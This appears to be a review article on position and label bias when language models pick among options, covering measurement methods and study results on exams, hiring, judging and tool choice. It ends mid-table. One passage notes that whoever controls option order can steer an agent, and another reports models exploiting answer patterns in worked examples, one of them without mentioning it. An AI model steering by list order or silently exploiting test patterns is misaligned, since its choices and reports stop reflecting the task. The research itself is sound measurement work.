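# Position and index bias when language models choose among options

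## What does it mean for a model to prefer a position?

When a large language model picks one item from a list, its choice can depend on where the items appear as well as what they are. Researchers call this position bias. They measure it by reordering the list and checking whether the model still picks the same item.

Suppose a recruiter pastes five job applications into a prompt, numbers them 1 to 5, asks a model for the strongest and gets the answer "2". The second application may be the best, or something in its text may make it look best. The model may also favour whatever comes second in a list, or the number 2 itself. Or it may have given the wrong number after its reasoning settled on the fourth applicant. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) includes an example in which Google's Gemma 3 reasoned to one answer to a school science question and then gave the letter of another.

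Nobody can tell from a single "2" which of these happened, so the field needs separate words for them. The applications are the candidates, or options, and their text is their content. A candidate's position is its place in the prompt, counted from the start of the list. Its label is the letter or number that the model gives as its answer. An index is a number that identifies a candidate. In the recruiter's list, the chosen applicant's position, label and index are all 2, so the list cannot distinguish them. They can differ in other tasks. A multiple-choice test uses letters as labels, and a variable named x17 in a logic formula keeps the index 17 wherever it appears.

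Models can prefer a number even when it doesn't label anything. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random integer and computed the probability of every possible reply. For the range 1 to 5, models with extra training in following instructions favoured 3 in 30 of 33 test conditions and almost never gave 1 or 5. The prompt contained no list, so position could not have caused this preference. The same preference could carry over when the numbers stand for applicants, though this experiment does not show that it does. The result would be index bias, a preference for certain index numbers whatever they name.

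### How a model arrives at "2"

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or letters. Given a text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation, and a fixed rule turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the rule as

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

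where $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting outside the model. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest score; a high temperature evens the probabilities out. The software around the model then either takes the most probable token, which is greedy decoding, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is sampling.

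The score of the token "2" depends on the whole prompt, including the order of the applications, so position can affect the choice. If two applicants are nearly tied, a slight position effect is enough to decide between them, and under greedy decoding it decides the same way every time. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) reports that, for a number between 1 and 30, Qwen3-8B assigned a probability of 0.53 to 15 and 0.47 to 17. Taking the more probable number gives 15 on every run, so a hundred identical answers would look like a firm preference even though the model is close to evenly split.

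Everything so far assumes that the model answers directly, so that the first token it writes is its choice. Some recent products, called "System One" models, only answer directly. They return a probability for each option after a single pass through the network and write no text. With other models, a user can get reasoning before the answer, either by asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt (chain-of-thought prompting) or by switching on a thinking mode, in which a model trained to reason this way first writes a long passage of reasoning. The final token then depends on that reasoning as well as on the list of options.

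Reasoning usually reduces position bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took exam questions with four options, moved the correct option to each position, and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the gap was 15.3 percentage points when it answered directly and 5.1 when it reasoned step by step. For the much larger GPT-5.2, it was 3.6 points either way. Li, Li and colleagues describe models in thinking mode as almost immune to position bias.

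That verdict probably holds better for exam questions than for matters of judgment. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original research proposal with a copy containing a planted flaw. Several reasoned longer and reported less confidence when the original came second. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models with the most visible position bias. The order could change its choice even when it had identified the flaw, which it had done in 92% of the cases where it chose the original in only one of the two orders.

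### Reordering as the test

The property that a position-biased model lacks has a name, permutation invariance: reordering the list should not change which candidate the model chooses. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, define it for a decision rule $R$ that takes a situation $x$, a question $q$ and an order of the options $\sigma$, and returns a probability for each option. The rule is invariant if

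$$R(x, q, \sigma) = R(x, q, \sigma')$$

for every situation, every question and every pair of orders. What has to stay the same is the candidate, and the label has to move with it. If the recruiter shifts the strongest applicant from second place to fifth, an invariant model changes its answer from "2" to "5". A model that answers "2" both times has picked two different people.

Li and colleagues use a looser definition, under which average accuracy should stay about the same whatever the order of the options. A model can meet this definition and still fail the strict one if it switches from right to wrong on some questions and from wrong to right on equally many others. *Maya a1* (2026) therefore reports item-level changes alongside accuracy.

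Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. The correct option was flashlights and extra batteries. They showed the four options in four rotations, so that each option appeared once under each of the letters A to D. The normal model chose the flashlights all four times. A degraded copy, with its internal numbers rounded to four bits to save memory, answered A all four times, whether A was flashlights, hats and sunscreen, raincoats and umbrellas, or insect spray and jackets. The content of the options still had a weaker influence on the copy's probabilities. Averaging these probabilities over the four rotations cancelled out the lean towards A, and the flashlights came out ahead with 0.38 against 0.24 for the runner-up.

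They selected that example by a rule designed to find such cases, so it shows a mechanism rather than a typical answer, but milder failures are common. Across four sets of questions, at normal precision, Qwen3-0.6B changed its answer under at least one of eight option orders on 77% of questions, and the larger Qwen3-1.7B did so on 55%. GPT-6 Luna, a current commercial model, does better, but Huang and colleagues found that shuffling the options still changed 13.2% of its answers, averaged over five sets of questions. It gave identical answers when they sent the same request twice, so random variation was not the cause.

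### What an even spread of choices shows

One way to detect position bias is to compare orders question by question. Another is to put the candidates in random order and count how often a model chooses each position over many questions. With five candidates, the one the model would pick on content alone has a one in five chance of being at any given position, whether or not it is the best. A model that ignores position will therefore choose each position about 20% of the time. This is the uniform baseline, and a clear departure from it points to position bias. Small departures may be due to chance, which typically moves each share by a little more than one percentage point over 1,000 questions.

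Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, remove chance from the order of the options by asking every question once per rotation, so that each option appears once in each position. If the model sticks to one option throughout, right or wrong, it chooses each position exactly once, whereas if it always answers A, all its answers fall on A. Only questions on which the model changes its choice of option can make the totals for the positions uneven.

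Two studies show departures from the baseline. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models dilemmas with ten possible responses, each reflecting the values of a different group of cultures, in a balanced order. For the Eastern European response, the first position drew 15.5% of choices and the eighth drew 6.4%, compared with a baseline of 10%. In *PerSo* (2026), which tested judgment about persuasion with two options in random order, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, close to the expected 50%. The other three, Gemma-27B and two versions of DeepSeek, chose the second option 60% to 65.5% of the time.

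A lean towards early candidates is called primacy and a lean towards late ones recency, both terms from the psychology of memory and judgment. In surveys, people tend towards primacy when they read the options and towards recency when they hear them, but *GYROval* (2026) points out that this rule does not transfer directly to a program that processes text. The favoured position also varies between models. Among the older models that *SCOPE* (2025) tested with five options, GPT-4o mini and the Llama models favoured the first, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the fourth or last, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the middle positions relatively often.

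How often a model chooses each position reveals very little about its position bias unless the options are in random or balanced order. Suppose a test has two options per question and the better option comes second three times out of four. A model that ignores the content on a random third of the questions and takes the first option, but judges correctly on the rest, will choose the first option on 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2 of all questions. It would look unbiased even though a third of its decisions had nothing to do with the options' content. A flawless model would choose the second option 75% of the time and would look biased. The human annotations in *PerSo* have this problem because the correct answer came second in most of the items the annotators saw. Their choices partly reflect correctness, so they cannot be used to measure human position bias.

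Randomising the order solves this problem but leaves two others. First, if a model leans towards the first candidate on some questions and the last on others, the totals can be even although many individual choices depend on the order. Ok and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often choices change as well as how they are distributed across positions. Second, position and label can be confounded. The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D too often, but D was always the last option, so its developers could not tell whether the letter or the position was responsible. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) separated the two by numbering candidates in reverse, so that the earliest had the largest numbers. The models they tested still favoured early candidates, which suggests that the bias came from position rather than number.

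Position bias in choosing also differs from the "lost in the middle" effect, in which a model overlooks a fact because it sits in the middle of a long text. In that case the model has to find the one passage that holds the answer, while choosing requires it to compare candidates. Li and colleagues observed both patterns. Document search generally worked best when the passage was at the beginning or the end, and multiple-choice accuracy was highest when the correct option came first.

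### Where the choices matter

Models now grade other models' answers, suggest diagnoses, rank search results and screen job applicants. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) had models choose among applicants and pooled the results over all six possible orders, because using a single order would have distorted them too much. Few everyday users do this. Software agents pick a tool or a button on a screen many times during a task, and Huang and colleagues note that usually nobody chooses the order of the options. The order comes from the page layout or the register that lists the tools, and anyone who controls it can steer the agent.

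Models can also guide a search, for instance by naming the variable on which a program should split a logic formula, setting it to true in one subproblem and false in the other. The uniform baseline is harder to justify here because the order of the variables may be meaningful, unlike the order of job applications, which a recruiter can shuffle without losing information. If the formula's author numbered the most important variables first, a model that keeps choosing low indices may be choosing well.

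## In multiple-choice tests, is it the place or the letter that sways the answer?

In an ordinary multiple-choice test, the first option is labeled A, so a model that tends to choose A could be favoring either the letter or the position. The difference matters outside exams because a preference for the first position would also affect a choice among job applications numbered 1 to 5, while a preference for the letter A would not.

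### Shuffling the letters and removing them

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of its letter. It tested 20 models on three sets of questions, including MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers first moved every correct answer to the same position. LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, scored 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and 54.1%, 50.1% and 41.2% when it was always B, C and D respectively. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best at C (74.2%) and worst at D (60.9%). LLaMA-30B outscored GPT-3.5 Turbo when every correct answer was A, although it had been 14 points behind with the options in their original order.

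Two measures summarise such results. If $A_j$ is the accuracy when the correct answer sits at position $j$ of $K$, and $\bar A$ is the average of these accuracies, then

$$\text{accuracy gap} = \max_j A_j - \min_j A_j, \qquad \text{recall spread} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_j (A_j - \bar A)^2}$$

LLaMA-30B has an accuracy gap of 27.0 points and a recall spread of 9.7. The recall spread can also be measured without moving any answers. A letter's recall is the share of questions the model gets right among those where that letter is the correct answer. The standard deviation of the four recalls was 8.5 for LLaMA-30B on the original test. Zheng and colleagues preferred this measure to counting how often a model chose each letter, because it is less sensitive to correct answers being unevenly distributed across the letters.

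They then shuffled the letters, so that a question might list its options as B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Each letter then appears in every position about equally often, so a preference for one position can no longer raise one letter's recall above another's. GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall spread on MMLU barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.1 points. In another experiment they removed the letters and had the model answer with the text of an option. The spread fell to 1.0 points, and any remaining spread should come from position.

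Zheng and colleagues concluded that letters mattered more than position. They called the effect token bias, meaning that the model gives some letter tokens extra probability regardless of what the options contain. Removing the letters cut the recall spread on MMLU by an average of 6.4 points across the 20 models. The remaining effect, that of position, varied irregularly. The spread fell from 17.4 to 2.6 for LLaMA-13B but only from 8.5 to 7.0 for LLaMA-30B, and it rose from 7.5 to 9.6 for Llama 2 13B. A rise could mean that the two biases had partly cancelled each other out before the letters were removed.

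Neither experiment changes only one thing, though. Shuffling the letters also makes the prompt odd, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. Any bias can have more effect when a model is less sure of its answers. Removing the letters also changes how the model answers, which may explain some of the fall in the spread. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out the whole option, while for the open models the researchers computed the probability of each option's text, adjusted for its length, and took the highest. Their correction method, PriDe, estimates a single combined preference for letter and position, so it doesn't need to separate the two.

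### Newer models, from small to very large

In October 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the answer-moving test on eight newer models. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, has 1.7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training sets. DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion. Asking every MMLU question once for each position of the correct answer took 56,168 tests per model and prompting style. The models answered directly or reasoned step by step, in each case with or without five worked examples in the prompt. None of them used thinking mode in this part of the study. The accuracy gaps, in percentage points, were:

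| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

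Li and colleagues conclude that both scale and reasoning greatly reduce position bias, but their figures support the claim about reasoning better than the claim about scale. With step-by-step reasoning and no examples, every gap was about five points or less, although DeepSeek-V3.2's gap grew slightly and GPT-5.2's stayed the same. In 2023, by contrast, the same technique lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall spread only from 5.5 to 4.5.

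For direct answers, the smallest model has the largest gap, but the gap does not shrink steadily as models get larger. Qwen3-235B has a gap of 12.1 points, nearly twice that of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has a gap of 8.1 points, compared with 1.6 for its smaller predecessor. Choosing a large model therefore does not reliably remove the bias when a test asks for only a letter, as many automated tests do.

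Worked examples can make the bias much worse. With five examples, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples may add their own bias, for instance if their correct answers are unevenly spread across the letters.

An experiment by Nowak and colleagues makes this plausible. They built 1,000 four-option questions out of random words and picked the correct option for each at random, so a model with no clues to the answer would score about 25%. In the answer-moving test, they put the correct answer at the same position in the examples and in the question. Some models then scored above 95% because they had picked up the pattern in the examples. OpenAI's GPT-OSS referred to the examples' answers in its reasoning, while Qwen3-8B used them without mentioning them.

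In the test by Li and colleagues, the examples stayed fixed while the correct answer moved. A model that copies from the examples would score higher when the correct answer is in the copied position and lower when it is elsewhere, which widens the gap between positions. GPT-5.2 seems largely unaffected by this when it answers directly, but with examples that include reasoning, its gap was 8.1 points, the largest of the eight models.

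### Other languages and thinking mode

The exceptions are larger outside English. Li and colleagues used translations of MMLU into four languages, with 1,425 questions each, and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the style that had worked well in English. These are the accuracy gaps, again in percentage points:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
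| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

With samples of this size, a gap of a point or two may be chance, but GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points in Chinese is not. It is slightly larger than the gap for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-32B is nearly even in four languages but has a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. Only DeepSeek-V4 stays below four points in every language. A small gap in English is therefore poor evidence that the same model will have a small gap in another language.

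The claim that thinking mode makes models almost immune to position bias is based on two models from one developer. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed less position bias with thinking switched on. DeepSeek-V4 already showed little bias with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so thinking mode could not reduce it much, and the model's accuracy was lower in that mode. Li and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to overthinking on simple questions. The result is encouraging, but the comparison left out GPT-5.2, the model with the most surprising exceptions.

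### Why a small accuracy gap can hide a strong preference

Suppose two models both choose A whenever they don't know an answer. The first knows 60 answers out of 100 and the second knows 95. If all the correct answers are at A, both score 100%. If none are, they score 60% and 95%. The accuracy gap is 40 points for the first model and 5 points for the second because the second has fewer questions it can't answer, although both behave identically on those questions.

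In general, if a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and otherwise chooses position $j$ with probability $p_j$, then

$$A_j = k + (1-k)\,p_j, \qquad \text{accuracy gap} = (1-k)\,(\max_j p_j - \min_j p_j)$$

If a model can answer 90% of the questions without guessing, a gap of 3.6 points would mean that, when it guesses, it picks its most common position 36 percentage points more often than its least common one. Larger models guess less often, so their gaps would shrink even if their position preference stayed the same. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that scale removes the preference.

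Real models are often only partly sure of an answer, and Ok and colleagues proved a version of the formula that allows for this. In their rotation test, the flip rate is the share of questions on which the model changes its chosen option. The accuracy gap is exactly the flip rate multiplied by the accuracy gap among the questions that flip. The flip rate can't exceed $K(1-\bar A)$, the number of options times the average error rate, so a model with an average accuracy of 98% on four-option questions can flip on at most 8% of them. Across 41 open models and 12 sets of questions, more accurate models flipped much less often (a rank correlation of −0.95), but accuracy was only weakly related to how strongly the changing answers leaned towards particular letters.

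In one of their examples, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A in all four rotations, so it was right only when A was heat. In the other three, heat received a probability of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and whatever was at A received the rest. If the model had been somewhat surer of the answer, it would have chosen heat every time, and the accuracy gap would not have shown the same bias towards A.

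Averages can also hide changes on individual questions. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used three-option questions about social bias, on which a model can abstain instead of choosing a substantive answer. A single fixed order of the options misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8% of the questions, the position of the options alone decided whether the model abstained.

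Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested four commercial models on five MMLU subjects, using every possible order of the options. Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's basic accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. The strongest models score above that range on standard MMLU, and Tamba argues that failing to detect bias there means "not measurable, not unbiased". The limits depend on the test and the sample, and Li and colleagues found gaps in strong models using far more questions. Tamba's warning still applies when an easy test shows no bias.

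Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that shuffling the answers on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, had no meaningful effect on the accuracy of eight reasoning models. On the larger of the two question sets, six of them scored between 93% and 99%, which left few wrong answers to redistribute. A random shuffle also leaves the correct answers spread over all five positions, so a model that leans towards A scores about the same before and after. The finding is good news for anyone who needs a fair exam score from these models, but it provides little evidence about how they choose when they are unsure.

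### Taking the question away

One way to make a model unsure is to hide the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, did this with exam questions for Ukrainian judges, showing models only the four options and putting the correct one at each position in turn. If a model ignores the options' content, its accuracy for each position is the share of times it chooses that position. The four accuracies then add up to 100% and average 25%, however strongly the model favors some positions, so an average above 25% must come from the content.

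Without the correction, bias can look like a faint ability to recognise the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the options in their published order, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A happened to be correct more often than the other letters.

Even this test does not isolate the effect of position for the strongest models. Without seeing the question, GPT-5.6 still averaged 26.5 points above chance, although Ovcharov had already removed items that a weaker model could guess. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 24 points above chance and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 8. This may be because some wrong options don't read like real law, or because test questions leaked into the models' training data, which is known as contamination. *Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) links answer bias strongly to contamination and gives the position of the options a relatively minor role. But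 Ovcharov's checks found no sign that the models had memorized the published exam.

### Letter or position in newer models

The study by Li and colleagues can't show whether the letter or the position causes the bias, because each letter always appears in the same position, with A first. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on exam questions for Chilean teachers and found that some models avoided D. They acknowledge the same limitation.

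Ovcharov found that some models avoided the first option, and that replacing the Latin letters with digits or Cyrillic letters left this essentially unchanged, which suggests that position is responsible. Zheng and colleagues had made a similar replacement in 2023, using the digits 1 to 4. They found no remarkable change in GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall spread, but counted this as support for a bias towards labels. Both readings are possible because the new labels keep their order. The first option becomes 1 instead of A, so a model could still be reacting to the label that begins a series. Lin and colleagues separated position from label order by reversing the numbers in long lists, and the preference stayed with the early positions.

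Tests on newer models also suggest that the letters sway the answer. Nowak and colleagues replaced A to D with identical dashes and asked 13 open models to write out their answers in full. Averaged over several sets of ordinary questions, the variance in accuracy between positions fell to about a third of its original value. As in the 2023 experiment, both the labels and the way of answering changed, so removing the letters may not explain the whole drop.

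Removing letters can also have the opposite effect. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examined where models put the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. The models placed it first more often when the options had no letters. Writing a question is a different task from answering one, but the result counts against a general rule that lists without labels are safer.

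Evidence suggests that both position and letter affect the answer, and their relative influence depends on the model and the task. Shuffling the letters is still the most direct test for multiple-choice questions, because it puts every letter in every position and still lets the model answer with a letter. The finding that letters matter more rests largely on that test, which was run on models from 2023.

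## What do models choose when the options are close or equal in merit?

Position can affect a model's choice most when the options are close or equal in merit. A choice between two good job applicants, two paint colors or five weather services often has no correct answer, or the best option is only slightly better than the next, so counting right answers can't measure the effect of position. Exam questions have correct answers, so a strong model seldom has to guess and any position bias rarely shows.

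### The swap test

With only two options, the test needs two prompts that are identical except that one lists A first and the other lists B first. If the model picks the same option both times, its choice depended on the content, but if it picks the same position both times, its choice depended on the order.

Suppose a recruiter has 100 jobs to fill, and for each job a model compares an internal applicant (A) with an external one (B) in both orders. The 200 answers might look like this:

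| Choice when A comes first | Choice when B comes first | Number of pairs | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 45 | content |
| B | B | 15 | content |
| A | B | 30 | order (first place wins) |
| B | A | 10 | order (second place wins) |

The model changed its choice in 40 of the 100 pairs, a flip rate of 40%. Its first-choice rate, the share of all answers that go to the option shown first, is 60%, or 120 of 200 answers. Each of the 60 pairs decided by content adds one such answer, and each of the 30 pairs in the third row adds two.

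If first place wins in a share $f_1$ of the pairs and second place in a share $f_2$, then

$$\text{flip rate} = f_1 + f_2, \qquad \text{first-choice rate} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(f_1 - f_2)$$

The flip rate shows how often the model's choice changes when the order of the options is swapped, and the first-choice rate shows whether the model favors the first or second position overall. A first-choice rate of 60% means the flip rate is at least 20%, but the flip rate can have any value when the first-choice rate is 50%, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

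Flips also distort the result of the comparison. The internal applicants won 75% of the pairs that content decided (45 of 60) but only 65% of all answers (130 of 200). Every flip gives one win to each side and so pulls the total towards 50%. If $q$ is A's share of the pairs decided by content and $f$ is the flip rate, A's overall share is

$$(1-f)\,q + \tfrac{f}{2}$$

A model that always takes the first option has a flip rate of 100%, so A and B each score 50%, whatever they contain. The totals alone make the model look perfectly balanced.

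A flip can also be random. A model that chose between two answers at random, with equal odds, would flip on half of all pairs without any position bias. *Judging the Judges*, a study by Shi, Ma and colleagues of 15 models that grade other models' answers, therefore uses three measures. Repetition stability is how often a model gives the same answer to an identical prompt, position consistency is how often it keeps its choice after a swap, and preference fairness is how evenly its flips are split between favoring the first position and favoring the second.

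### Résumés and paint colors

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) chose pairs of options that were close in merit. They had GPT-4o-mini write résumés at four levels of quality for each of four professions. They also asked each model they tested to suggest paint colors for a child's room, with colors of comparable merit at each of four levels. At each level, they kept pairs in which the model did not consistently prefer one option.

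With the temperature at zero, three small models chose colors almost entirely by position, taking the same place in at least 98% of comparisons at every level. At temperature 1, where answers vary more, these were the first-choice rates in percent, including a later test of the larger Claude 4 Sonnet:

| Task | Model | Highest quality | Second level | Third level | Lowest quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
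| Résumés | GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Résumés | Claude 3 Haiku | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Résumés | Llama 3 8B | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |
| Colors | GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Colors | Claude 3 Haiku | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Colors | Llama 3 8B | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Colors | Claude 4 Sonnet | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

Every model favored the first option when both were very good and the second when both were poor, although the quality level at which the preference switched differed between models. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with a standard it learned in training, which makes it more likely to choose the first option if that option is above the standard and less likely if it is below. They know of no similar effect in people.

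The pattern is consistent, but it comes from few pairs. Each model saw one pair of colors per level, and one pair of résumés per level and profession. For GPT-4o-mini, the lowest level of the color test was a choice between onyx and obsidian, which may differ from the other pairs in more than quality. Because all the pairs were near-ties, the percentages show how strongly position can affect a choice when the options are otherwise similar, but not how often it would decide the choice between ordinary applicants.

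Yin and colleagues argue that position often overrides a model's real preference, though taking the first option is a harmless way to break a tie if the model is indifferent. In their invented example, a model values option a at 5 and option b at 5.1, and being first adds 0.2. At temperature zero, whichever option comes first wins, so the two look tied. If a higher temperature adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the value of the first option, a wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and b wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first. Over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference.

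The researchers looked for preferences hidden by position bias by running 600 comparisons per pair at temperature 1. One option won significantly more often in 8 of the 12 color pairs and 5 of the 12 résumé pairs. Most margins were small, but Llama 3 8B chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time. At temperature 0, it had chosen whichever of the two colors came second. The test couldn't show whether Claude 3 Haiku preferred one of two weak résumés, because the model chose whichever came second almost every time, even at temperature 1. That gives each résumé about half the wins whether or not the model has a preference.

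The invented example also shows why flip rates from different studies are hard to compare. Order determines the model's choice whenever a position's advantage is larger than the difference in merit, so the flip rate depends on both how biased the model is and how close in merit the paired options are.

In the résumé test, position usually mattered more than gender. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favored position 92.8% of the time when a man competed with a woman, and 93.6% of the time when both candidates had the same gender. Gender mattered mainly when the position bias was weaker. At the second quality level, GPT-4o-mini chose the first candidate 41% of the time when that candidate was a woman and 6% when it was a man.

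### Paired CVs with 22 models

Rozado (2026) tested far more models on a similar task in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*. Each model read a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a male name and one with a female name, and explained which candidate was better qualified. The test covered 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each, and every pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. This produced 30,690 usable decisions.

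The candidate listed first won 63.5% of the time. Of the 22 models, 21 favored the first candidate, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favored the second. Rozado reports no flip rate, but by the formula above, an average first-choice rate of 63.5% means the order would decide at least 27% of such comparisons.

In a variant of the experiment, the candidates appeared as "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" instead of under their names, each in both positions. Candidate A won 52.3% of the time, so the label A added 2.3 points to an even split, while first place had added 13.5 points in the version with names. This suggests that position mattered more than the label, unlike in the early multiple-choice experiments, where the letter seemed to matter more.

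Rozado's result also seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' finding that models leaned towards the second résumé at most quality levels, but the quality of the CVs may explain the difference. Rozado had 13 leading models write the CVs and told them to include realistic qualifications and achievements, so the CVs probably resemble the best résumés in the other study. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same 22 models CVs of varying quality.

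### Product descriptions and short stories

The order of the options can determine a model's choice in many comparisons, even when nobody has selected the pairs for being close in merit. Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. The models saw each pair in both orders. They tended to choose the model-written text, a tendency the researchers call AI–AI bias.

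Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed these data. For 27 runs from January 2025, the records show which position the model chose. The order of the options decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. The rate of choosing the first option ranged from 11%, when GPT-3.5 judged film summaries by GPT-4, to 92%, when Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions by Mixtral. This rate could also vary for the same model and task, as two runs of the same film comparison with GPT-3.5 on one day gave 11% and 49%.

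Some of these flips are probably random, because each pair usually appeared only once in each order. Even so, leaving out the items decided by order changed the share of choices for the model-written text by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42 points in the most extreme run.

The distortion can also create a false finding. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones about 20 percentage points less often than it chose other models' descriptions over human ones, so it seemed to dislike its own style. But order decided 72% of the comparisons that involved its own text and only 26% of the others, which pulled the result for its own text much closer to 50%. Among comparisons decided by content, the difference was 2 points in favor of its own text. The main finding of AI–AI bias still holds, because choices decided by order can only weaken a measured preference by pulling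 it towards 50%.

These models are old, but a more recent benchmark also found high flip rates. The developer LechMazur (2026) had models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, rate each from 1 to 7 and pick a winner. According to *Ingest*, a summary of the benchmark, the April 2026 version covered 193 pairs of stories and 27 models. The median model flipped on 45% of the pairs for which it gave clear verdicts. On average, the story shown first won 63% of the time and was rated 0.26 points higher. Mistral Large 3 was the main exception, rating the second story higher.

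GPT-5.4, at a high reasoning setting, had the highest flip rate, at 66%. Given a pair of stories about a midnight bakery, it answered "1" in both orders, so it picked a different story each time. This is strong evidence that thinking models' near-immunity to position bias on exam questions doesn't carry over to close judgments. When two stories are nearly identical, reasoning may reveal little difference between them.

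Models in this benchmark could decline to pick a winner, so a low flip rate isn't always a sign of firm judgment either. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but it gave usable verdicts on only 55% of the pairs. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had relatively low flip rates and decided more pairs, which makes them better choices for anyone who needs a verdict on every pair.

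### Three, five and ten options

Yin and colleagues also tested sets of three options, in all six possible orders, because a preference for the middle cannot show up with only two. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the first of three top-quality résumés 90% of the time. At the three lower quality levels, it chose the middle résumé 86%, 92% and 82% of the time. When the options were colors, Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle one 69% of the time at the lowest quality level.

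Llama 3 8B did the opposite on one set of colors. At temperature zero, it chose the first and last options equally often and never the middle one, much as people best remember the beginning and end of a list. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a standard from training doesn't explain a preference for the middle.

Software agents face longer lists when they pick a tool (an outside service such as a weather forecast or a translator). In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) built ten groups of five interchangeable tools and, for each group, wrote 100 requests that any of its tools could handle. Each model received every request five times, with the list rotated so that every tool appeared once in every position. The model wrote brief reasoning before each choice.

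They measured bias by the total variation distance from an even split,

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{5}\right|$$

where $P_i$ is the share of choices that go to position $i$. The result is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. It is 0 for a model that chooses all positions equally and 0.8 for one that always chooses the same position. The same formula, with tools in place of positions, measures how strongly a model favors particular tools. The averages over the ten groups were:

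| Model | Position bias | Tool bias |
|---|---|---|
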